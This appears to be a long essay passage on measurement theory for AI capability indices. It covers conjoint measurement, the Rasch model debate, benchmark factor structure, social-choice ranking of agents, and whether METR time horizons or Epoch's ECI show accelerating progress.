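Measurements of length clearly give more than an order, because two rods laid end to end can match the length of a third. One member of the British committee held that a law of sensation was meaningless until somebody explained what adding sensations would mean. If measurement always required this kind of addition, ability probably could not be measured.

In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that measurement doesn't require laying objects end to end. Their theory of conjoint measurement applies when two factors jointly produce an outcome, and it uses only the order of the outcomes. Luce (1965) gives the example of kinetic energy, which depends on mass and speed. A light, fast object can have as much energy as a heavy, slow one. A physicist can construct scales for both mass and speed by noting which combinations have more energy than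 others.

For AI systems, the factors would be an agent's ability and a task's difficulty, and the outcome would be how often the agent passes. Suppose A passes the harder task Y exactly as often as B passes the easier task X. A's lead over B must then exactly offset Y's extra difficulty. If B also passes Y exactly as often as C passes X, B's lead over C offsets the same extra difficulty, so the two leads are equal. This comparison uses only the match between pass rates in each pair. It would work whether the matching rates were 60% and 45% or 90% and 20%, and it doesn't assume an S-shaped curve.

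The method works only if the results meet certain conditions, or axioms. Davison, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *A Multidimensional Model to Facilitate Within Person Comparison of Attributes*, list four, which can be put in terms of agents and tasks:

- **Single cancellation.** If A passes one task more often than B does, it doesn't do worse than B on any other. If X is easier than Y for one agent, it isn't harder for another.
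- **Double cancellation.** If one ability gap outweighs one difficulty gap, and a second ability gap outweighs a second difficulty gap, the combined ability gap must outweigh the combined difficulty gap.
- **Solvability.** The scales have no holes, so for any change in difficulty there is a possible level of ability that exactly makes up for it.
- **The Archimedean condition.** No gap is infinitely larger than another, so enough small steps will eventually cover any distance.

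When results meet these conditions, one can assign a number to every agent and task so that the pass rates follow the order of the differences between the agents' numbers and the tasks'. Luce and Narens (1983) note that any two such sets of numbers differ only in their zero and unit. The order of the results is therefore enough to establish that ability has an interval scale.

### Double cancellation on a table of nine results

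Suppose three agents attempt three tasks many times.

| Agent | Task X | Task Y | Task Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 35% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 10% |

No interval scale fits these results, even though the order of agents and tasks is consistent. A does best on every task and C does worst, and every agent does best on X and worst on Z.

1. A passes Y more often than B passes X (80% against 70%). A's lead over B is therefore larger than the step in difficulty from X to Y.
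2. B passes Z more often than C passes Y (35% against 30%). B's lead over C is therefore larger than the step from Y to Z.
3. Adding the two, A's lead over C must be larger than the whole step from X to Z, so A should pass Z more often than C passes X.
4. In fact A passes Z 40% of the time and C passes X 50% of the time.

If the same rising curve turns gaps into pass rates for every task, no choice of six numbers for the agents and tasks can remove the contradiction, whatever the curve's shape. There would have been no contradiction if A had passed Z 55% of the time.

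Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science*, explains why some comparisons give no information about the sizes of the gaps in ability and difficulty. If A is more able than B and X is easier than Y, A will do better on X than B does on Y, whatever the sizes of the gaps. A comparison is informative only if it sets a more able agent on a harder task against a less able agent on an easier one, as all three comparisons in the example do. Larger tables allow longer chains of reasoning, and an interval scale has to satisfy all of them.

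Passing such tests would not settle whether capability scores give more than an order, because no finite set of results can directly test solvability or the Archimedean condition. It also isn't always clear whether data have failed the tests. Davison and colleagues report that when researchers checked the axioms on human test data, some of the many checks succeeded and others failed.

Such checks are easier to run on AI systems than on people, because a model retains nothing from its earlier attempts. But it takes about 200 attempts in each cell to distinguish a true pass rate of 40% from one of 50% with reasonable confidence, and METR usually runs six to eight.

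### Michell's charge against psychometrics

In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, separates two tasks of measurement. The scientific task is to show that an attribute is quantitative, meaning that its levels have definite gaps and ratios as well as an order. The instrumental task is to build procedures for estimating its amount. Michell argues that psychologists took up the instrumental task without ever doing the scientific one.

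*Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (Michell, 2000) makes the charge harsher by calling psychometrics a pathological science, one whose members accept a hypothesis without seriously testing it and then ignore the fact that they haven't. Michell partly blames Stevens's definition of measurement as assigning numbers by a rule. Under that definition, any such rule counts as measurement, so the question of whether the attribute is quantitative never comes up. The later paper also gives motives for claiming to measure, which gave psychology the standing of a science and, after the Second World War, helped to win research grants.

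Michell calls the underlying mistake the psychometrician's fallacy, which *Thorndike's Credo* summarises as the belief that all ordered attributes are quantitative. An attribute can be ordered without being quantitative. A mineral that scratches another is harder, but the scratch test doesn't show how much harder. Michell also doubts that psychologists yet know what a quantity of ability would be. Their theories can explain why one problem is harder than another, but not why it would take exactly twice the ability. AI research has the same difficulty. A program with two interacting faults is harder to repair than a program with one, but no theory predicts how many ECI points separate them.

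In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) concede that the charge applies to older methods, which simply add up test scores. They reject it for item response theory, because researchers routinely test its models against data and often discard them. Such a test checks several assumptions at once: that the trait is quantitative, that it is the only trait that matters, and that the curve has the right shape. If the model fails, it may be hard to tell which was wrong. Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that no science tests a hypothesis in isolation, so this difficulty is hardly a sign of pathology.

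In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), Michell answers that the charge was against psychometricians, not their models, and that what an experiment tests depends on what the experimenter already accepts. The 2008 paper also explains that a good fit may prove little because test makers usually start with a large set of questions and drop those that fit badly. With enough trimming, they can make a test that fits almost any model.

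Epoch AI's rule for including models in the ECI is less open to this objection, because it ignores how well their scores fit the shared curve. However, Epoch AI lets the amount of noise differ between benchmarks. If a benchmark doesn't follow the curve, the fit can treat its scores as noisy and give them less weight, so the index can still appear to work.

*In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*, a reply from supporters of the Rasch model, argues that Michell's standard is impossible to meet. It reasons that no behaviour depends on exactly one trait, so with enough data any set of results would violate some cancellation condition, and nobody could ever measure a psychological attribute. This is a good objection to demanding perfect results, but it doesn't excuse researchers from checking the conditions. They could report how large the violations are, as a surveyor reports how far the angles of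 a measured triangle are from adding up to 180 degrees.

### The dispute over the Rasch model

In the Rasch model, a pass rate depends only on ability minus difficulty, which appears to be exactly what conjoint measurement requires. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) makes the connection in its title. In 1977, Hubert Brogden showed that pass probabilities that follow the model satisfy the cancellation axiom, and concluded that people and test questions then share an interval scale with a common unit.

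Some defenders say that abilities can even be added. Suppose two people work on a question separately until they reach the same verdict, right or wrong. *Fundamental Measurement*, a note for users of the model, says that their combined ability is the sum of their separate abilities, each measured from the question's difficulty. The arithmetic is correct. If two agents are each one logit above a task, each passes it 73% of the time. When they agree, they are both right 88% of the time, which is the pass rate of an agent two logits above the task.

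But the pair doesn't have a fixed place on the scale. Suppose both agents have an ability of 1. On a task of difficulty 0, the pair performs like a single agent with an ability of 2. On a task of difficulty 2, each agent passes 27% of the time and the pair only 12%, like a single agent with an ability of 0. The result of joining two agents therefore depends on the task, unlike the length of two joined rods, which is the same wherever one lays them.

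Critics also object that the axioms hold for the model's probabilities rather than for observed results. Borsboom and Mellenbergh, who defend the model, agree that nobody can observe these probabilities. The table of nine results shows why this matters. Fitting the Rasch model to the table, with the same number of attempts in every cell, gives these pass rates:

| Agent | Task X | Task Y | Task Z |
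|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87% | 77% | 46% |
| B | 75% | 61% | 28% |
| C | 48% | 32% | 11% |

The contradiction is absent from the fitted table because B now passes Z less often than C passes Y, so the second step of the argument no longer applies. But the fitted table would have satisfied double cancellation whatever the agents had done, so the axioms are tested only if somebody compares the fitted rates with the observed ones. With eight attempts per cell, the fit would look excellent, since a standard chi-squared test would need about 135 per cell to reject it here at the 5% level.

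Michell argues that better observations would turn an interval scale into an order. If testers could remove every accidental influence on performance, each agent would pass every task up to its level and fail every task above it, a pattern known as a Guttman scale. If A passed a task that B failed, we would know that A was more able, but not by how much. Michell compares this to an astronomer who sees planets around a hazy star and finds that they vanish when the haze clears.

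Borsboom and Mellenbergh partly answer this with realism, the position that a trait exists whether or not a test reveals it. On this view, removing the luck would remove evidence about the size of the gap, but the gap could still exist. Michell's point is still a reason for caution about logits, because halving the spread of the luck would turn a one-logit gap into a two-logit gap without changing either agent, just as playing best-of-three matches widened an Elo gap.

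Much of the apparent luck in AI systems' results comes from consistent differences between tasks. GPT-5's mixed record on METR tasks of similar length, for example, came largely from tasks that it either always passed or always failed. A more uniform set of tasks could therefore give a steeper curve and change the number of logits between the same two models.

### Why unequal slopes break the structure

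Even if the defenders are right about the Rasch model, their argument doesn't cover the ECI. The ECI gives every benchmark its own slope, and according to Davison and colleagues, Brogden also concluded that models with a separate slope for each question fail the axioms.

Single cancellation requires the same benchmark to be harder for every model. WeirdML and ARC-AGI violate this requirement because they have the same ECI difficulty but different slopes. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. The harder benchmark is therefore ARC-AGI for the first model but WeirdML for the second.

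The order of the models is unaffected, since a higher ECI means a higher expected score on both benchmarks. But the method of comparing gaps fails, because it uses the difference in difficulty between two tasks as a common measure for two ability gaps, and here that difference changes sign as ability rises.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh consider exactly equal slopes extremely unlikely in any set of questions, so discarding benchmarks until the remaining slopes were equal would probably fail. They also argue that measurement is possible with unequal slopes. Able people may overthink a question that less able people find straightforward, so which of two questions is harder can depend on a person's ability, even if intelligence is a quantity. On this view, conjoint measurement is one useful check among several and does not define measurement.

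This defence shows that capability could be a quantity despite the crossing curves, but not that ECI points are equal amounts of it. To show that they are, Epoch has to rely on its assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped formula. Somebody could double every gap above 150, so that 160 became 170, and redraw the benchmark curves to match without changing any predicted score. Epoch could fairly object that the redrawn curves have a kink at 150 and that one simple formula for dozens of benchmarks is better. But this objection holds only to the extent that the benchmarks follow the formula.

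### Mokken scaling

In 1971, the Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken published a method that doesn't assume a particular curve shape. It requires only that the chance of success on each task rises with ability and that the curves for different tasks don't cross.

The table of nine results meets both requirements, so Mokken's method applies and ranks the agents A, B, C and the tasks X, Y, Z, even though no additive interval scale fits the results. WeirdML and ARC-AGI meet only the first requirement, so they can help to rank models but can't be ranked against each other in difficulty.

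When scores give only an order, the size of the gaps between them has no meaning. An order is enough for a buyer who wants the most able model, but a buyer deciding whether an improvement justifies twice the price needs either a scale with meaningful gaps or a direct test on the work in question. Michell cites a textbook on these methods, according to which an order is sufficient for many uses of tests. He complains, though, that even researchers who use Mokken's method still assume there is an underlying quantity that the method merely fails to reveal.

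### Where AI researchers place their scores

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies Stevens's scale types to AI. A place on a leaderboard is ordinal. Training time, energy use and parameter count are on ratio scales. Perrier's example of an interval scale is a hypothetical capability score from item response theory, because the differences between scores have meaning but the zero is arbitrary.

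This follows common practice, but an arbitrary zero doesn't make a scale an interval scale, and by Michell's standard, claims about the differences still need evidence. Perrier also says that the axioms a set of systems satisfies should determine its type of scale, and that finding the right type for each attribute is a major challenge. He warns that a single scale of capability might not exist if systems excel at different tasks. His table is better read as a proposal for what such scores might achieve than as a finding about existing scores.

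Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson of MIT argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2026) that every evaluation assumes some theory of what capability is, usually without stating it. A plain average assumes that all questions are equally informative. Item response theory assumes that a hidden ability affects the chance of success. A third family of models lists the skills a system has mastered instead of placing it on a single scale. In these models, a problem that involves addition and subtraction requires both skills.

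The choice of scoring method can change how models rank. Suppose a test has two questions of difficulty 0, one with a slope of 2 and the other with a slope of 1. One model answers only the steeper question correctly, and another answers only the shallower one correctly. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but item response theory estimates the first model's ability at 0.42 and the second's at −0.42, because it gives the steeper question twice the weight.

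Jo and Wilson don't say which theory is correct, and they mention Mokken scaling as another option. They propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators would record and justify their assumptions. They also argue that evaluators need to adapt theories made for people before applying them to AI. Human test theory treats mistakes as random, whereas a model's mistakes can depend systematically on the wording of the question, the model's settings or the preceding conversation. If a model does badly with a benchmark's wording, asking more questions worded the same way won't average the error out.

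### How temperature got its scale

People could once only rank temperatures from colder to hotter. Stevens notes that they marked off equal intervals of temperature by equal expansions of a fluid. This assumes that the fluid expands evenly, which nobody could check without already having a thermometer. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang, describes how physicists solved this problem.

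Two capability indices could give both of Epoch's anchor models the same scores but disagree on the score of every other model. Thermometers disagreed in a similar way. The earliest ones showed only whether one thing was warmer than another. Later makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the distance between them into equal parts. Thermometers containing different liquids then agreed at both fixed points but disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read about 44 and a water one about 26.

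In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers without knowing the true temperature, by checking whether instruments of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, but air thermometers agreed even when he varied the density of the air inside. Meanwhile William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without referring to any particular substance. His experiments with James Joule then let physicists calculate how far a gas thermometer departed from that definition, and so correct the imperfect instruments they had used to develop the theory.

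AI evaluation has no counterpart to Thomson's theory, so nobody can yet define an equal step in ability independently of the tests. Evaluators could already use Regnault's approach by building one scale from half of the benchmarks and another from the rest, then checking whether the two agree on the sizes of the gaps between models as well as their order. Ho and colleagues found a stable rate of progress when they left out different benchmarks, which is encouraging, but every fit used the same S-shaped curve, so a distortion caused by the curve could have appeared in all of them.

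## Whether one order can hold agents with different strengths

Even an order without units requires any two agents to be comparable. If one model is better at writing code and another at reading images, somebody has to decide how much each skill counts before ranking one above the other. This decision is unnecessary if the models that are better at one skill are also better at all the others.

### How far benchmarks agree

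Benchmarks mostly rank models in similar ways. Among pairs of benchmarks with enough models in common, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 across categories. But if scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a rank correlation of 0.73 put nearly a quarter of model pairs in opposite orders.

Factor analysis and the related method of principal components estimate how much of the variation in scores a single number could account for. One number would account for everything except noise if ten benchmarks all measured the same ability, but only about a tenth of the variation if they measured ten unrelated abilities.

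A single factor usually explains a large share of the variance in language models' benchmark scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 model configurations that had taken all 12 benchmarks in a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first component captured 79% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70% in another dataset. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives a typical figure of 40–60% for human intelligence tests.

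However, part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Ten-year-olds beat five-year-olds at both reading and running, but this doesn't mean one ability underlies both. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of release date cut that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the 95% interval for the drop included zero. A single ranking is therefore probably less trustworthy for models released in the same month than for those released years apart.

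Researchers don't agree on how many dimensions there are. According to Zhu, earlier studies found one, three and eight, partly because they used different rules for deciding which factors to keep. One common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it is larger than what a table of random numbers of the same size would usually produce. Under this rule, Zhu found one dimension, while *Cost-Efficient Estimation* found up to three.

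A dimension too weak to pass this test may still be useful. Zhu took four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, hid each in turn, and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of the 11 explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This improvement was small, and the simple average did better when the prediction methods were based on decision trees, though those methods fitted the data less well.

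None of these figures explains why one dimension dominates. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations that would fit much the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but models improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers work on each. A single order would be much less secure in the contingent world, because models could rank differently on different abilities once developers' priorities diverged.

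Krakauer reports a possible sign of such a breakdown. On four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among models released after September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. But the second group contained only four models, too few to establish a trend. Zhu's 2026 figure of 79%, though from different benchmarks, suggests that there is still one main dimension.

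### Specialised models

A model's specialisation shows in its residuals, the differences between its actual scores and the scores predicted from its place on the single scale. Some Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on the image-based GeoBench. Ho and colleagues found that Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on SWE-bench Verified. They consider this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks involving images.

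Epoch AI found a similar pattern without assuming a curve. The first component captured only about half of the variance. The second, which was only borderline significant, gave positive weight to office tasks and operating a computer, and negative weight to video, visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

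Models can have different strengths even within one subject. On FrontierMath, either Gemini 3 Flash or Gemini 3 Pro seems to have solved more of the hardest tier, while the other solved more of the easier tiers. Which model is better at mathematics depends on how much weight the hardest problems are given.

An index can still rank such models, but their order may depend on its mix of benchmarks. For example, splitting a coding benchmark in two moved P ahead of Q. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain. AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, would be an extreme case.

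Time horizons vary even more between domains. In July 2025 METR estimated that the best models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in software, science questions and mathematics contests. Their horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40–100 times shorter. Poor tools may explain part of the difference, since OSWorld, the paper behind one of the benchmarks, attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR's estimate for OSWorld is also rough, because METR had only overall scores and had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

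Such differences don't by themselves rule out a single order of models. If every model's horizon were 50 times shorter for operating a computer than for writing software, the models would rank in the same order on both. The differences are a bigger problem when comparing models with people, because a model could be ahead of a given person in one domain and far behind in the other.

### People and models on one scale

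Tests that rank people well may rank models badly, and vice versa. Most people find the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI easy, but those without scientific training do little better than guess on the graduate-level questions in GPQA Diamond. Many models have done well on GPQA Diamond but struggled with ARC-AGI. The *ADELE technical blog* suggests that AI may need a different range of tests from humans, just as testers use different tests for children and adults.

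Educational testers call the underlying problem differential item functioning. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) defines it as a systematic difference between groups in the chance that people of equal ability answer a question correctly. In its simplest form, a question is harder for one group by the same amount at every level of ability. For example, a mathematics problem that relies on the rules of cricket would be harder for students who have never seen the game, however good they are at mathematics.

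To detect it, testers compare members of the two groups who have the same ability. But they usually have to estimate ability from the same test, so they must assume that at least some of the questions are fair. Suppose people and models get these average results:

| Group | Puzzles | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 27% |
| Models | 27% | 95% |

Two accounts fit the results perfectly. Either the puzzles are fair to both groups, in which case people are 3.9 logits more able and the science questions are biased in favour of models, or the science questions are fair, in which case models are 3.9 logits more able and the puzzles are biased in favour of people. In the earlier example of two exams, nine of the ten shared questions agreed, so the examiners had a reason to drop the tenth. Here no majority of the questions agrees, and adding more puzzles would create one only by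 changing the mix of questions.

A task's difficulty can also depend on the language it is presented in. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' results on the same questions in English and in other languages, correcting for the overall difference between languages. On average, 48% of the mathematics problems in MGSM and 32% of the questions in MMLU differed significantly in difficulty from the English version. Across both benchmarks, the average shift would change a model's chance of answering correctly by about 22 percentage points on a question it would otherwise get right half the time. The worst case was Swahili, where 69% of the MMLU questions shifted.

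An operator can't assume that a translated question is the same anchor as the original. If enough questions keep their relative difficulty in translation, the operator can use them to link the two languages. Such questions are harder to find for comparing people with models, because the two groups differ in much more than language.

### Tasks as voters

When different tasks favour different agents, the results can be combined like votes in an election. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) proposes Voting-as-Evaluation, which treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents by performance. Only the agents' order on each task counts, so game scores, running times and percentages don't need a common unit.

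This approach also brings in the best-known difficulty in the theory of voting. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule always produces a complete and consistent order, whatever the ballots.
- If every voter ranks A above B, the result does too.
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
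- No single voter always determines the result.

People want the order of two agents on an absolute scale not to depend on which other agents are in the pool. The third condition corresponds to this requirement, and a leaderboard that meets the other three conditions can't meet it.

Three agents and five tasks are enough to show the effect.

| Place | Tasks 1–3 | Tasks 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | C | A |
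| Second | A | B |
| Third | B | C |

With only A and C in the pool, C wins three tasks to two and leads by 70 Elo points. Then B joins. The Borda count, a common voting rule, gives two points for each first place and one for each second, so A gets 7 points, C gets 6 and B gets 2. A also leads C by 53 Elo points if each task counts as a win for the higher-placed agent in every pair. A and C have performed as before, but C lost to B on two tasks and A never did.

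Some other voting rules would keep C first, because they always choose the Condorcet winner, the candidate that beats every other one head to head. C qualifies because it beats both A and B on three of the five tasks. But there isn't always a Condorcet winner. Suppose three tasks rank the agents A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A beats B on two tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Any complete order must reverse at least one of these majorities, and if the agent outside that pair were removed, majority rule would rank the pair the other way.

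Evaluators also have to choose between other desirable properties. One is that the Condorcet winner always wins, and another is that an agent that wins on two separate sets of tasks also wins on the combined set. Lanctot and colleagues point out that no rule that always names a definite winner can guarantee both. They favour maximal lotteries, which satisfy both conditions by giving agents probabilities instead of always naming one winner. The probabilities come from a Nash equilibrium, as in Nash averaging, but the payoff is the number of tasks on which one agent beats another minus the number on which it loses. In the three-task cycle, each agent gets a probability of 1/3. Adding copies of an agent doesn't affect how the other agents rank.

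Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use the order of agents on each task. If scores on different tasks shared a unit, evaluators could add them up, and adding B would not change the totals for A and C. Averaging percentages works this way, but it assumes that a percentage point is worth the same on every benchmark. Someone who doubts that assumption and accepts only the order on each task has no general way to combine those orders into a complete ranking that doesn't depend on which other agents are in the pool.

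### Finding the order with the fewest disagreements

One response is to accept some dependence on the pool and choose the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise results. In the five-task example, the order C-A-B contradicts four of the 15 results, the fewest of the six possible orders, and A-C-B contradicts five. Checking every order is impractical with many agents, since even 20 agents have more than two quintillion possible orders.

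Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, approximate this ranking by giving each agent a rating θ. When a task ranks agent a above agent b, the method adds a penalty of

1 / (1 + e^((θ_a − θ_b)/τ)),

where τ sets how sharply the penalty changes. The penalty is close to 0 if the ratings strongly agree with the task and close to 1 if they strongly disagree, so the total approximates the number of contradictions. A computer then adjusts the ratings to make the total as small as possible. In an Elo fit, by contrast, the penalty for a wrong prediction keeps growing with the rating gap, so a few unexpected losses can cost an agent first place even if it beats every rival head to head.

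The 2025 paper proves that Soft Condorcet Optimization ranks the Condorcet winner first if one exists. In a test on 31,049 Diplomacy games among 52,958 human players, its ranking came closer than those from Elo or the voting rules to the best possible ranking for games left out of the fit. Its ratings are meant only to put agents in order.

Elo's faults may matter less in practice than these examples suggest. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared ranking methods on two sets of data, one artificial and one from eight agents on 57 Atari games. At each step, a method chose a task and two agents, received their scores and updated its ranking. The table gives the share of agent pairs ranked in the wrong order, averaged over 10,000 steps. The artificial tasks mostly gave similar rankings, and the two results for Nash averaging come from different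 versions of the method.

| Method | Artificial tasks | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Elo | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Nash averaging | 8.8% | 10.6% |

Elo was reliable on both datasets. Averaging scores did best on the artificial tasks and worst on Atari, even though every game's scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Nash averaging did badly on both, probably because it relies mainly on the hardest tasks, where the rankings can be unusual.

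These results show that Elo is good at finding a single order, but not that such an order exists. The artificial data was built around a true ranking. Atari had no true ranking, so the ranking with the fewest disagreements across the 57 games was used instead. Soft Condorcet Optimization looks for this same ranking, which gave it an advantage. In fifteen of the games, at least eight of the 28 pairs of agents were ordered differently than in this ranking.

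### Leaving some agents unranked

Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to replace the complete order with a partial one, in which agent A outranks agent B only if A is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. If each is better on some task, neither ranks higher. The comparison uses only the scores of A and B, so adding another agent can't change it. Adding copies of a task can't change it either.

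But the rule leaves too many pairs of agents unranked when there are many tasks. Suppose A has a 95% chance of beating B on each of 50 tasks, independently. A will beat B on all 50 only 8% of the time, so in most tests neither would outrank the other, even though A would win on almost every task.

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, used a looser rule. They trained agents at DeepMind in XLand, a vast collection of games in simulated 3D worlds, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. They wanted agents that rarely failed completely, were competent at many games and had broad abilities, and they argued that no single number could express all three aims. Instead, they compared agents as follows:

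1. For each game, divide the agent's score by an estimate of the best possible score. This estimate comes from the best mixture of the agents trained so far.
2. Sort the agent's results from worst to best and record the value at every percentile from 0 to 50. The first of these 51 numbers is its result on its worst game, and the last is its median result.
3. Call one agent better than another only if it is at least as good at all 51 percentiles and strictly better at one or more.

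Leaving out the percentiles above 50 favours breadth, because an agent gains nothing from excelling at a minority of games if it scores zero on the rest. The rule also doesn't depend on which games an agent is good at, so it can rank agents that the task-by-task rule would leave unranked.

| Agent | Game 1 | Game 2 | Worst | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Q | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

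P counts as better than Q because it is ahead at every percentile up to the median, but Q is far better at the second game, so anyone who wanted an agent for that game would choose Q.

The XLand rule also depends on which agents are in the pool. If a new agent triples the best known score on game 1, P's result falls to 0.3 and Q's to 0.07. P's worst result is still higher, at 0.3 against 0.07, but Q's median is now higher, at 0.43 against 0.3, so P no longer outranks Q. Stooke and colleagues accept this moving standard because nobody knows the optimal score for every game in advance. They use the rule to judge whether each new generation of agents improves on the last, not to give an agent a permanent place on a scale.

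A partial order of language models would probably still rank the best models of 2026 above those of 2023, while leaving many pairs of close rivals unranked. A buyer choosing between two such rivals would have to decide which tasks matter most. With a single score, the people who designed it have already made that decision by choosing the benchmarks and weights.

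## Whether equal gaps mean equal progress

A ranking of models that everyone agreed on would show that the best models of 2026 are better than those of 2023, but not whether progress has sped up, because that depends on the sizes of the gains. Suppose the scores in three successive years are 1, 4 and 9. The gains are 3 and then 5, so progress seems to be accelerating. Taking the square roots or logarithms of the scores keeps the years in the same order but changes how the gains compare. The square roots are 1, 2 and 3, which is steady progress, and the logarithms are 0, 1.4 and 2.2, which is slowing progress.

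On an interval scale, where only the zero and the unit can be changed, the answer can't reverse like this. Doubling the scores and adding 10 gives 12, 18 and 28, and the second gain is still 5/3 of the first. A claim that progress has doubled in speed therefore requires an interval scale, while a claim that models have become twice as capable also requires a true zero.

### A straight line and an exponential

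The best ECI score has risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024. Time horizons have grown exponentially, and *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts their recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. AI progress might therefore look steady to someone who saw only the ECI graph, but seem to speed up every month to someone who saw only the time-horizon graph.

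Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the ECI trend and METR's time-horizon trend are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that about 5 ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings, or sevenfold growth, which is not far from the tenfold growth on METR's scale.

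Lewis finds a similar relationship in METR's own results. A model's horizon roughly doubles with every 6-percentage-point increase in the share of METR's tasks it completes. The table uses results from METR's older set of tasks, which Epoch AI republished.

| Model | Average score on METR's tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10% | About 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 36% | 5.4 minutes |
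| GPT-5 | 70% | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 4.8 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the score roughly doubled while the horizon grew 54-fold. Both measures come from the same attempts at the same tasks.

Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from people, because the time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Somebody who can recall 7 × 8 in a second might need weeks with a textbook to answer one question from a doctoral exam in mathematics. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies human time by ten, a model that improves by one step a year would have horizons of 1, 10 and 100 minutes in successive years, although its ability rose in a straight line. As evidence, Lewis says psychologists usually find that differences in ability multiply or divide response times instead of adding to them. METR's own engineers, for example, were about ten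 times as fast as its contractors on tasks taken from METR's code.

This account is plausible, but Lewis accepts that the numbers fit either view. Perhaps ability grows in proportion to hours and human intuition compresses it, much as the eye compresses differences in brightness. Saying that horizon growth sped up in 2024 already assumes a logarithmic scale, since exponential growth measured in plain hours is always speeding up. On the logarithmic scale, a change from threefold to tenfold growth a year is a change from 1.6 to 3.3 doublings a year.

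### Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Lewis uses two successive versions of Claude to test the idea that ability is proportional to hours. He gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 a horizon of 719 minutes, a gain of 426 minutes. If every minute represented the same amount of progress, this one update, which Anthropic released about ten weeks later, would be a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

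On a logarithmic scale, the same update is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. This comparison seems much closer to what users of the two models would say.

Lewis acknowledges that the example is somewhat extreme. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, and at that value the gain would be only 25 minutes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes Opus 4.6 as slightly above the trend at 50% success, and on the trend or slightly below it at 80%. Measured by 80% horizons, the update is about 40% as large as all earlier progress combined.

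But the oddity isn't specific to Opus 4.6, because in any steady exponential, the gain over one doubling time equals all the gains before it. The step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than all progress up to Opus 4.1, at both success rates. Lewis calculates that, measured in hours, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On Ho and colleagues' benchmark-based scale, it was less than twice as large.

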